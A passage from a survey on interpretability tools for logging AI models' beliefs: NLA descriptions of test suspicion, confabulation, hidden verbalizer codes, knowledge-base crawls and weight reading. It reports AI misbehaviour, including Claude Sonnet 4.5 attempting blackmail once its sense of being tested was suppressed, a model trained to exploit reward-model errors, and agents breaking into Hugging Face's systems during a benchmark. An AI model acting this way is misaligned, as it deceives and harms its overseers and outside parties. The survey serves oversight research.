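To study test suspicion in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. They flagged a transcript if a grading model judged that at least one description treated the situation as a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. Rare grading mistakes add up under this rule. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of transcripts.

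To check the method, the team made three changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion.

| What the team did | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compared 16 evaluations with real use | More suspicion in evaluations | Over 5% of transcripts flagged in 10 of the 16, including 7 in which the model never voiced suspicion; 2 of 50 real coding sessions flagged |
| Pushed activations towards or away from "this is a test" | More or less suspicion, depending on the direction | Changed as expected in all six evaluations |
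| Rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic | Less suspicion | Lower or unchanged in all 11, with several differences small enough to be noise |

For the second test, they found the direction by comparing activations from two similar prompts, only one of which said that the model was being tested. For the third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts. For example, an exam question about an unknown compound became a message from a chemist who had just made the compound in the lab.

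Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond in the same way to these changes. This explains the first and third results well, but the second less well, because the direction came from an explicit statement about testing. The NLA could also be detecting testing as a topic. Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, in which the model had no obvious reason to think it was being tested. Better evidence would be the model's behaviour, such as the blackmail attempts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made only after Gurnee and colleagues had removed "fake" and related concepts.

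The NLA can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it, and even the descriptions of tokens next to those statements didn't mention it. The team therefore advises against reading the percentages as credences. Flagging 20% of transcripts doesn't mean that the model has a credence of 0.2 that it is being tested, or that it suspects a test 20% of the time.

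### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLAs often confabulate, stating a false detail as if they had found it in the activation. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims in each description that it could check against the original text. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named people, places or works and 24% of those about other details. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, the NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

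Sviatoslav Chalnev saw the same pattern in a very similar system he developed independently, an NLA for Qwen3-8B described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026). For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the NLA produced a description of Sarah giving away marbles, which had the right event structure but the wrong details. Even so, the reconstructor could match a description to the correct activation 95.7% of the time from a pool of 1,000. Chalnev concluded that this mostly confirmed that the round trip worked and showed little about the quality of the descriptions.

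Some details may be missing from the activation itself. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B's activations. After correcting for chance, the probes were about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject. In other cases, the verbalizer misses details that the activation does contain. When Chalnev's system described activations from simple arithmetic problems, it mostly gave numbers such as 5, 10 or 12, whatever the answer was. Yet on medium-difficulty problems, a linear probe could recover the first digit of the answer every time.

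Repetition is a useful sign that a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that true claims were more likely than false ones to appear at several tokens. In five transcripts where the model switched languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language it was about to use and almost never any other, which supports their finding about the Russian user. But a filter that kept only repeated claims would also remove any belief that the model used at only one token.

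The team also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. The pattern was too noisy to be a reliable test of individual claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that it reflects how closely a claim relates to the text rather than whether the claim is true, since a related falsehood also helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation. If the reward favoured truth, false claims should have become rarer during training, but the team found that they stayed about as common.

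The rate rose on other models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three openly available models. An index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects rose as the FVE increased, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the text did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave three other names. The descriptions still contained plenty of information, since a model that read only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

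Most of this criticism is based on small open models. *Some observations about NLA explanations* finds that these models' NLAs mostly describe surface features of the text, and that the descriptions for Claude seem considerably better. Even so, three-quarters of the checkable details in the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions were false.

### Why a false sentence can earn a high reward

Šekrst and Geld imagine a description in which a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not change the score. So a description must identify the activation to earn the reward, but it can still be wrong about what the activation does.

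Lek and colleagues found a further problem, which is that the reward can ignore true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description narrows this down to east or west. The reconstructor still has to give a single direction. If it guesses east, the squared error is 0 when it is right and 4 when the answer is west, for an average of 2. Without the description, the four possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. In general, the lowest possible average error is

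2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit the description. Ruling out possibilities earns nothing unless it changes the length of that average.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. If north and east look equally likely from the noisy copy, the description now helps the reconstructor choose between them. Compared with ordinary training, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B and from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B, but most claims were still unsupported.

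Researchers disagree about how much the details contribute. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time in descriptions from a released NLA, and the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. His test can miss real effects, so he treats this as a lower bound. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description reduced FVE by 0.219, compared with 0.072 for replacing its topics and style. Both results could be right if the details give overlapping clues, since changing one would then matter much less than changing all of them.

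About 90% of the details in that NLA's descriptions were unsupported, so the post's author added a reward for names and numbers that appeared in the original text. After 800 more training steps, the share of details found in the text had risen from 12% to 42%, while FVE had barely changed (0.413 to 0.419). The false details therefore weren't necessary for reconstruction. But this remedy could be harmful for a thought log. For example, when the idea that Opus 4.6's user was Russian first appeared, nothing in the text supported it. A check against the text would have counted the NLA's most useful discovery as a confabulation, and a reward based on that check would have made the verbalizer less likely to report it.

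Checking a description against the text therefore doesn't show whether it matches the model's beliefs. A description can be wrong about the text and still report what the model believes. The verbalizer can also work out what the text probably said and draw conclusions that the model never drew, so that the description is true of the text but false of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses, reading them for themes and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that often no other method could confirm or refute descriptions of hidden goals and unspoken suspicion, and detecting these is among the main reasons for building the tool.

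### Looking for hidden codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code that carries information human readers don't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. These changes would break a code that depended on exact wording or order. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summarising the descriptions or removing their contradictions lowered FVE much more, but those changes also removed ordinary information.

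Dingeto did find codes in small artificial settings where he knew what each activation contained. In all five runs of ordinary training, the reconstructor learned to depend on false wording. When he replaced it with a reconstructor trained separately, the share of this wording that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, made a similar swap with two released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from a different NLA family could use the descriptions to tell true accounts from false ones just as well as the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, so it and the model that writes the descriptions may have developed a few conventions of their own.

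Denamganaï also proved that no reconstruction score can rule out a code. Suppose the verbalizer always swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalized", and the reconstructor swapped them back. FVE would be the same, but readers would get the rewards backwards. Paraphrasing might not reveal the swap, since "even numbers are penalized" would still be wrong when translated into French. Such a thorough reversal seems unlikely in practice, because both models start from ordinary English summaries.

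### Choosing between similar claims

A thought log has to distinguish a model's actual belief from similar beliefs that the model doesn't have. Denamganaï tested whether NLA descriptions are precise enough for this. For each of about 95 conversations, he had a model write short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two claims changed. Another model read the NLA's description and chose the account that fitted it best. Its choices were scored on a scale where 0% meant choosing without useful evidence and 100% meant choosing perfectly. With the original wording of the true account, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. When it read the conversation instead, it scored nearly 100%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which of several conversations an account came from, with scores of 58–74% for Qwen across different ways of reading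 them. They evidently conveyed the subject of a conversation but few of its specific facts.

An overseer could have read all these facts in the conversation, so Denamganaï also tested something that the text alone couldn't settle. He gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran them again without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could partly detect this from the activation, with an AUROC of about 0.73 for Qwen and between 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint. He read only one token per question, so descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned it.

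Other tests have gone better. Denamganaï cites work by Blank and colleagues on questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as asking for the chemical symbol of the element with atomic number 26. NLAs often named the missing step (iron), although nearly every description also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. *NLAs read thoughts beyond the J space* reports that a researcher inserted concepts such as "loneliness" and "justice" into activations. The NLA named them almost perfectly, including those the model couldn't report, and made no false identifications in the control tests. Naming a single inserted concept is easier than stating a whole belief that arose naturally. When the same researcher tried the NLA on a model tracking the length of a line, the descriptions were vague and partly made up, while the J-lens showed the number.

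## Listing the beliefs stored in the weights

A belief that a network isn't using, such as what the payroll password is when nobody has mentioned payroll, does not appear in its activations. Listing the network's stored beliefs therefore requires either asking it questions that elicit them or finding them in the weights, and researchers have made much more progress with questions.

### Crawling outwards from Dallas

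*Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) extracts facts from a language model much as a search engine finds web pages by following links. The program prompts the model for facts about one thing, picks out the names of other things in the answers, and then prompts it for facts about those. It stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dallas, state, Texas).

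A simple crawl from Dallas might begin like this, with invented answers:

| Name taken from the queue | Triples the model returns | Names added to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | (Dallas, instanceOf, city), (Dallas, state, Texas), (Dallas, founder, John Neely Bryan) | Texas, John Neely Bryan |
| Texas | (Texas, instanceOf, US state), (Texas, capital, Austin), (Texas, yearOfStatehood, 1845) | Austin |
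| John Neely Bryan | (John Neely Bryan, isA, person), (John Neely Bryan, founded, City of Dallas) | City of Dallas |
| Austin | (Austin, instanceOf, city), (Austin, namedAfter, Stephen F. Austin) | Stephen F. Austin |
| City of Dallas | (City of Dallas, instanceOf, city), (City of Dallas, state, Texas) | none |

After five questions the crawl has 12 triples, and Stephen F. Austin is still in the queue. The program doesn't ask about "city" or "1845" because they aren't names. It then merges the duplicates "City of Dallas" with "Dallas" and "isA" with "instanceOf", which leaves 10 triples. One of them gives Austin as the capital of Texas, although nobody had asked about Austin or capitals. The crawl needed only one name to start from, not a list of propositions.

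Cohen and colleagues crawled a version of GPT-3, going at most two steps from each starting name. Their biggest problem was that the model invented answers. With their simplest prompts, only 54.6% of the triples from one-step crawls and 43.4% of those from two-step crawls were true. They then found questions that the model got wrong and added them to the prompt with the answer "Don't know". If the model named the basketball player Klay Thompson as Bill Clinton's child, for instance, they would add the question about Clinton's children. They also asked about each name and relation in several wordings. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 83.3% for one-step crawls and 82.0% for two-step crawls.

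This clearly helps anyone building an encyclopedia, but it may not improve a record of the model's beliefs. Cohen and colleagues did not distinguish answers the model was unsure about from answers it had learned from false text. In the second case, "Don't know" removes from the record a false belief that the model holds, and false beliefs are among those an overseer most needs to see.

### A hundred million triples

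Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, ran a far larger crawl on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and called the result GPTKB. They started from Vannevar Bush, who imagined a system of linked documents in 1945. The crawl reached MIT in one step and Alan Turing in two, and the team stopped it at a depth of ten. They asked for all the facts about a name in a single prompt, and had the model decide which objects were names because early attempts had followed translations and stray phrases.

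The crawl queried the model on 5.8 million names and returned 101 million triples about 2.9 million of them. That is about 17 triples per question, and nobody had to think of any of the triples beforehand. The crawl took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs.

The model had used 788,000 different names for relations, which the team reduced to 567,000 by grouping similar ones. They merged two entries for people only if they had the same birth date, similar names and at least 30% of their triples in common. They did not merge duplicates of other things, so the river Elbe appears under five names. Three of those entries give its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. This inconsistency is useful for our purposes because it suggests that the model has no settled belief about the river's length.

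To estimate accuracy, Hu and colleagues took 1,000 triples, searched the web for each, and had another language model check it against the results. The search results supported 31% and contradicted 7%. Nearly all the rest were plausible but unconfirmed. Some of the names were invented, such as a series of fictional agents that differed only in their numbers. Larger models did better in a comparison on about 20,000 names per model. Web searches confirmed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples, 69% of Llama 3.1 70B's and 78% of GPT-4o's. The team estimated that a full crawl of GPT-4o would cost about $825,000.

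These figures measure how well the triples match the web, but a record of beliefs should match the model. Repeating the same question is a better test of whether it does. Hu and colleagues asked about Vannevar Bush 100 times, and most of the answers fell into two groups, 52 with about 21 triples each and 32 with about 38. The 52 shorter answers contained 79 different triples, so a single answer gave only about a quarter of these, though some of the 79 were probably rewordings. Triples that appear in nearly all 52 answers are good candidates for beliefs, while one that appears only once could be a guess.

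The number of triples also depends on the prompt, which suggested 5 or 10 facts for obscure subjects and 50 to 100 or more for famous ones. About 860,000 names have 10 triples each. The total of 101 million is therefore not a count of GPT-4o-mini's beliefs. Hu and colleagues treat the crawl as a lower bound, because better prompts might bring out more.

The crawl also shows, on a large scale, the one-way recall that Berglund and colleagues found with Tom Cruise and his mother. Of 318,000 triples that name someone's spouse, only 8,000 have a matching triple in the other direction. Some of the reverse triples may be missing simply because the model left out the marriage when asked about the second person.

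Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, crawled GPT-4.1 for $14,000 and again got about 100 million triples, this time covering 6.1 million names. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) uses the term "epistemic twin" for the goal of such projects, a comprehensive symbolic copy of a model's knowledge. The newest version, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), merges duplicates during the crawl and has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million names.

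### Does a crawl end, and does it repeat?

Neither of the first two big crawls ran out of names to query. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested whether smaller crawls would by restricting each to one topic: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* or the German share index DAX 40. They ran ten English crawls of GPT-4.1-mini on each topic, and all 30 finished without being stopped. The Babylon crawls took about three hours and found an average of 1,670 names and 11,671 triples.

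In Italian, German and French, the Babylon crawl was still running after 96 hours because the model kept slightly varying names it had already given, such as "Elam's government" and then "Elam's government during the Babylonian period". Some other models had similar problems even in English. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples when the researchers stopped it, over 200 times as many as GPT-4.1-mini. Most were invented, and some were about the Central Bank of Iraq, which was founded in 1947. Teuken got stuck adding "-mu" to the end of a king's name. A crawl that doesn't end is therefore more likely to mean that the model is inventing things than that it knows a lot.

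Crawls that did end agreed only partly. The Jaccard index for the names in two Babylon crawls averaged 0.33, even with identical settings and the model's randomness set to zero. At that score, two lists of 1,670 names would share about 830. When near-synonyms such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" counted as the same, 58% of names had a match in the other crawl. Agreement was better for well-known names than for obscure ones. Starting the crawl from a different name made almost no difference, but when the language changed, only about 22% of names had a match. Part of that gap may come from the difficulty of matching names across languages, but an English crawl could also miss beliefs that would readily appear in a model's Arabic answers.

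One crawl found seven facts about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Mesopotamian myth. Of the other nine crawls, one found the same facts and eight found nothing about the bull. Gaps like this can arise even when the model has the information. If an answer happens to leave out the one name that leads to the bull, the crawl never reaches the bull or anything that can be reached only through it.

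Giordano and Razniewski recommend combining several crawls. For their published versions, they kept only triples that appeared in at least three of ten crawls, which would exclude the Celestial Bull. Keeping every triple from all ten would include it, along with many more invented ones. For a list of beliefs, it seems better to keep every triple and record how often it appeared.

### What questions miss

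This kind of crawl leaves out most of common sense. The prompt includes an instruction to return nothing for subjects that aren't named entities, so the crawl has no entry for salt or for any of Dennett's everyday beliefs about it. Triples also represent conditional beliefs poorly, such as what a model expects to happen if it refuses a request. A model that has learned not to reveal the payroll password can also decline to answer.

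Even a cooperative model may fail to state a fact that it represents. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens by scoring possible answers to a question in two ways. They pair each correct answer with each incorrect one and define the model's knowledge of the question as

K = (number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (number of pairs)

With two correct wordings and three wrong answers, there are six pairs. If the correct answer scores higher in five of them, K is about 0.83. K measures *external* knowledge when the scores come from the probabilities the model gives to its output, and *internal* knowledge when a probe computes the scores from the model's intermediate computations. A model has hidden knowledge if its internal knowledge is greater than its external knowledge.

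In the three open models that Gekhman and colleagues tested, internal knowledge exceeded what the models' outputs showed by 40% on average. In the most extreme cases, the internal scores ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model didn't give it once in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a 0.3% chance of appearing on each attempt would be missing from all 1,000 only about 5% of the time, so the true chance was probably lower. A crawler that asks each question even a hundred times is unlikely to find such a fact.

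The internal scores could reveal the hidden fact only because someone supplied the correct answer to the model, so this method again needs a list. It is also debatable whether hidden facts are beliefs in the sense used here. The model can identify the correct answer when it is given one, much as a person may recognise a name in a multiple-choice test without being able to recall it. But if the fact never affects what the model writes, it fails the condition that the model use what it represents.

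Training can also hide facts. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous material by training it further. In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined openly available models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights. A crawl of one of these models could therefore miss facts that are still there.

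### Describing what training changed

Developers who suspect that further training has given a model a new belief can compare its weights before and after. If training changes the weights from W to W + ΔW, anything new the model has learned must come from ΔW, but ΔW is only a very long list of numbers.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel et al., 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method for training models to describe changes to their own weights in words. The researchers first trained many copies of a model, each on material they had chosen, so they knew the right description of every change. They then trained an adapter that, when attached to any of these copies, makes it answer a question about how it has changed. In small-scale tests on altered copies that were not used to train the adapter, the models accurately described hidden behaviours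 and new facts they had learned.

With the adapter, the model uses its altered weights to compute the answer instead of reading ΔW as a list of numbers, so the method trains it to answer one very open question about itself. Like an activation oracle, the method relies on generalizing from changes with known descriptions to changes without them. An oracle can learn to ignore a belief that is present throughout its training. This method may avoid that failure, because the change differs in every copy and is always part of the correct answer. It still can't describe what the model believed before the extra training, which is most of what any model believes.

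Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, without training anything. Their results suggest that further training mostly reuses what neurons already do, and that these comparisons help an auditor find behaviours that someone has hidden in a model.

### Giving the raw numbers to a language model

In early November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what a small network was for by reading its weights as text. They gave Astra the 17,253 weights of a network trained to play a simple video game and asked it to name the game. Astra had no tools and couldn't run the network. It named the correct game for all four networks they tried, which played Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

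The next day, the programmer Simon Willison repeated the test on his laptop with a much smaller model. The model recognised Pac-Man after 46 minutes, with a stated confidence of 72%, and also recognised Pong and Breakout (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*).

The task is easier than it sounds because the network's first layer has separate weights for each square of the game's grid, and the prompt labelled the inputs with names such as "agent" and "moving objects". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to map how strongly the first layer responds to each square. In Breakout, the map for "agent" shows a horizontal line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. Goedecke thinks a person could recognise at least three of the games from these maps.

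Another experiment is closer to detecting a belief or a goal. Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights which language model had been trained to flatter its users. It succeeded in three out of three pairs once it could also see how the models' attention layers responded to texts it had chosen, but guessing would do as well one time in eight. Astra didn't read raw numbers in the most widely reported result either, where it fixed a small Qwen model that kept repeating itself. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra wrote Python programs to do it.

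Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 times as many weights as one of the game-playing networks, and nobody has labelled the inputs to its middle layers. So although a language model can clearly get some meaning out of raw weights, listing another model's beliefs this way is still a long way off.

### Facts spread over many neurons

A neuron is a more practical unit to read than a single weight. Each neuron in an MLP layer computes one number from the vector it receives, then adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by that number. For a layer with n neurons, the total is

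a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

The vectors w₁ to wₙ are weights, so a researcher can examine them without running the network, unlike the activations a₁ to aₙ. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applied the J-lens to these vectors to find the words that each neuron makes more likely. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B makes "John" more likely. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, so a complete catalogue would have 458,752 entries, far fewer than the number of triples in GPTKB.

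Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons, partly because the same neuron is often active on unrelated texts and partly because facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that the first problem is smaller when they looked at what a neuron adds, not just when it is active. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. To study the second problem, they switched neurons off until the model got a fact wrong. This usually took many neurons, which fits Meng and colleagues' tracing results for MLP layers. But the neurons that mattered generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be readable even when it is spread over many neurons.

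Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found something similar in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small number of strong activations. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron they studied does. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

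A catalogue of neurons would list concepts rather than facts. The "John" neuron helps the model name both John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its entry would be labeled "John" and would contain neither fact. To recover a fact, you also need to know which neurons work together and what activates them. Shone and Dunlap could see this because they began with a fact and a prompt that elicited it.

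Neurons may therefore be most useful for checking a crawl. If GPT-4o-mini's weights were public, a researcher could take a triple from GPTKB, prompt the model for the fact again and see which neurons produced the answer. An answer that came from neurons for the particular person would look like a stored belief, while one that depended mainly on a title, as GPT-2 XL's guess about Madame de Montesson did, would look like a guess generated in response to the question. This wouldn't help with facts that the crawl missed. Finding those in the weights would require working out which of the 458,752 neurons belong together without a prompt to activate them.

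## Keeping a continuous record while the network runs

One crawl of a network's stored beliefs can remain useful for months, but the network's active beliefs can change with every token. Recording active beliefs requires reading the activations throughout a conversation and turning the readings into searchable entries. Chalmers specified the inputs and outputs of a thought-logging system, but not the steps in between. The reading methods covered so far suggest what those steps might be.

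### From activations to entries

Someone has to choose which layers to read, and one layer shows only part of what a model computes. For example, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "Mars" in earlier layers than the answer, "red", so a log of only the later layers would have left out "Mars". The choice of layer can also determine whether a log reveals a hidden motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed errors in the system scoring its answers, such as by putting chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the scoring system favored chocolate. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned the scoring errors, while an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the individual preferences but not the errors behind them.

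The choice of tokens matters too. In that experiment, the scoring errors came up most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so it may be worth always reading the tokens where a model is about to start something, such as a reply or a tool call.

The next step is to turn each reading into log entries, which takes some judgement because a description mixes several kinds of claim. At the line break in the couplet about the carrot, the NLA's description of Opus 4.6 included a remark about humorous verse, a heading ("Foolish poetry!") that wasn't in the prompt, and several guesses that the next line would involve a rabbit. A useful log would reduce this to something like "plans to end the next line with 'rabbit'". Another language model can do this, but it may introduce its own errors.

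Each entry needs the fields in Lewis's format: a proposition, an attitude, a degree and a time. For a language model, the time is a token position. Each entry should probably also name the method that produced it, since a truth probe and an NLA go wrong in different ways. Chalmers adds that some of a network's propositions may have no English equivalent, in which case the log would need new notation to express them even approximately.

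Neighbouring tokens often produce nearly the same entry, so a program has to merge repeats. Because NLA descriptions are ordinary text, language models can search, group and summarise them. The merged entry should record the number of repeats, since claims that appear at several tokens are more likely to be true. But the program shouldn't merge entries just because their wording is similar. "The user is Russian" and "the user speaks Russian" are different propositions, and a belief that a file exists should stay separate from the later discovery that it doesn't.

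A program can then flag entries for people to look at. An error rate that hardly matters in a small sample becomes a serious problem here. If the program wrongly flags one description in a thousand and reads 10,000 descriptions from each conversation, it will raise about ten false alarms per conversation. Requiring flags at several neighbouring tokens would remove many of these, but not those where the same mistake repeats from one token to the next.

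Finally, someone has to store the log, preferably with the evidence behind it. With 10,000 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the activations from one layer of a 10,000-token conversation take up 200 megabytes. Keeping only the text and recomputing the activations when a question comes up takes far less storage, but this works only while the model is still available. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the evaluation organisation METR, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), its investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. They had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. Saving the activations behind flagged entries as the model runs would keep that evidence available even if the model later is not.

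### Logging reasons and mechanisms

A log entry such as "believes that the answer is 491" doesn't show why the model believes it. Chalmers proposes *reason logging*, which would link each attitude to any earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it, and *mechanism logging*, which would identify the internal parts responsible for it. He expects reason logs to be most useful to ordinary readers and mechanism logs to be most useful to scientists.

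The arithmetic problem with the rigged calculator shows what both might look like. A log of how Opus 4.6 answered it could contain these entries:

| Moment | Entry | Reason | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calling the calculator | Believes that the answer is 491 | Its own arithmetic | Features for numbers ending in 91 |
| After the calculator replies | Believes that the calculator returned 492 | The calculator's reply | Unknown |
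| When answering | Reports 491 | Its belief that the answer is 491 | Features for numbers ending in 91 outweigh the calculator's result |

The middle entry is an assumption, since the transcript shows only that the model received 492. Even so, an overseer could see from the links that the model had overridden a tool's result, which neither its answer nor a plain list of beliefs would show.

Researchers can test a link by changing the earlier belief and checking whether the later one changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. The number of runs needed grows quickly. A log with 100 entries has 4,950 pairs in which the earlier entry could be a reason for the later one, and each pair needs at least one extra run. The test can also miss a real reason. If a model reaches "Austin" both through Texas and by a shortcut, removing one route may leave the answer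 unchanged. Tracing features can find many links at once, but it works well on only a minority of prompts.

An NLA can't fill in the mechanism field. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it describes what an activation encodes at one point, but doesn't show how representations combine across layers or which part of the activation led to a given sentence. A log that includes mechanisms would therefore need at least two methods running together.

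### Why goals and credences are harder

The table shows how far current tools can fill each field.

| Field | What can fill it today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | NLA descriptions, or propositional probes | False details in the descriptions; fixed lists for the probes |
| Attitude | Truth probes for belief, the wording of NLA descriptions for the rest | Few ways to check a goal |
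| Credence | The output of a truth probe | May reflect the probe's uncertainty instead of the model's |
| Time | The token where the reading took place | The belief may have started earlier |
| Reason | Interventions and feature tracing | Many extra runs, and some real reasons missed |
| Mechanism | Features and neurons | Incomplete, and hard to connect to whole propositions |

Researchers can train a probe for beliefs because they know some facts about the world, such as whether the key is in the chest. They have no such facts about a model's goals. A developer knows what training rewarded, but the model may be pursuing something else that earned the same reward. Chalmers therefore thinks it isn't obvious how to extend probes beyond belief.

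A log of a system's beliefs can also help researchers infer its goals. On a principle that Chalmers discusses, a system wants something roughly when it acts in ways that would achieve it if its beliefs were true. Inferring a goal from behaviour therefore requires knowing the system's beliefs. For example, a chess program that moves its queen to f8 may believe that the move wins and want to win, or believe that the move loses and want to lose. If a researcher can read from the activations that the program expects the move to win, that rules out the second explanation.

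It is also easy to mistake a habit for a goal. Adly Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that was active when the model flattered its user. Chalmers points out that a system can flatter people without aiming to, or even having a concept of flattery. An entry reading "Goal: flatter the user" would need more evidence than an active feature, such as the model trying new ways to flatter when the usual ones stop working.

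Even if the log lists the right goal, it is harder to assign a number to a desire than to a belief. Credence has fixed end points, but Chalmers notes that desire has no obvious equivalent, so "wants to win, 0.8" has no clear meaning by itself. The log could instead record the program's preferences, such as winning over drawing and drawing over losing.

Whether a model has an objective that it would deny if asked is still a research question. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists it among the questions that a future AI system, trained on many experiments on another model, should be able to answer.

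Credences are also difficult to record, because several other numbers look like them. An entry that reads "believes that the user is a doctor, 0.7" could mean that the model is 70% sure, that the reading method is 70% sure what the model believes, or that the claim appeared at 70% of the tokens. A truth probe gives 0.7 when about 70% of the training statements with similar activations were true, but the model could have been certain about all of them and wrong about 30%. When an activation oracle gives the same answer in 14 of 20 attempts, the resulting 0.7 measures the oracle's consistency. A log should keep these numbers in separate fields and leave the credence blank if nobody has measured it.

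Chalmers suggests extending causal tracing to sentences such as "It is 50% likely that ...". This would find the activations behind a model's statements about its own uncertainty. Researchers would still have to check whether the same activations affect its choices, for example whether a model that assigns rain a 50% chance recommends an umbrella more often than one that assigns it 5%.

### The cost of describing every token

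The NLAs for Claude write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at just one layer means generating 5 million tokens. The experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* limited descriptions to 150 tokens, which would reduce the total to 1.5 million, still 150 times the length of the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and the transcripts they audit are commonly longer than that. They also rule out describing every token a model produces during training.

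Building the NLA takes additional computing time. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors. Developers may not have to train a new NLA each time they update a model. The team found that an NLA trained on one version generally worked on later ones, though they didn't study this carefully.

Reading a random sample of tokens is far cheaper. Fifty descriptions of 500 tokens each come to 25,000 tokens, but a sample can miss beliefs that appear only briefly. If a belief is visible at a fraction f of the tokens, the chance that a random sample of n tokens misses it is

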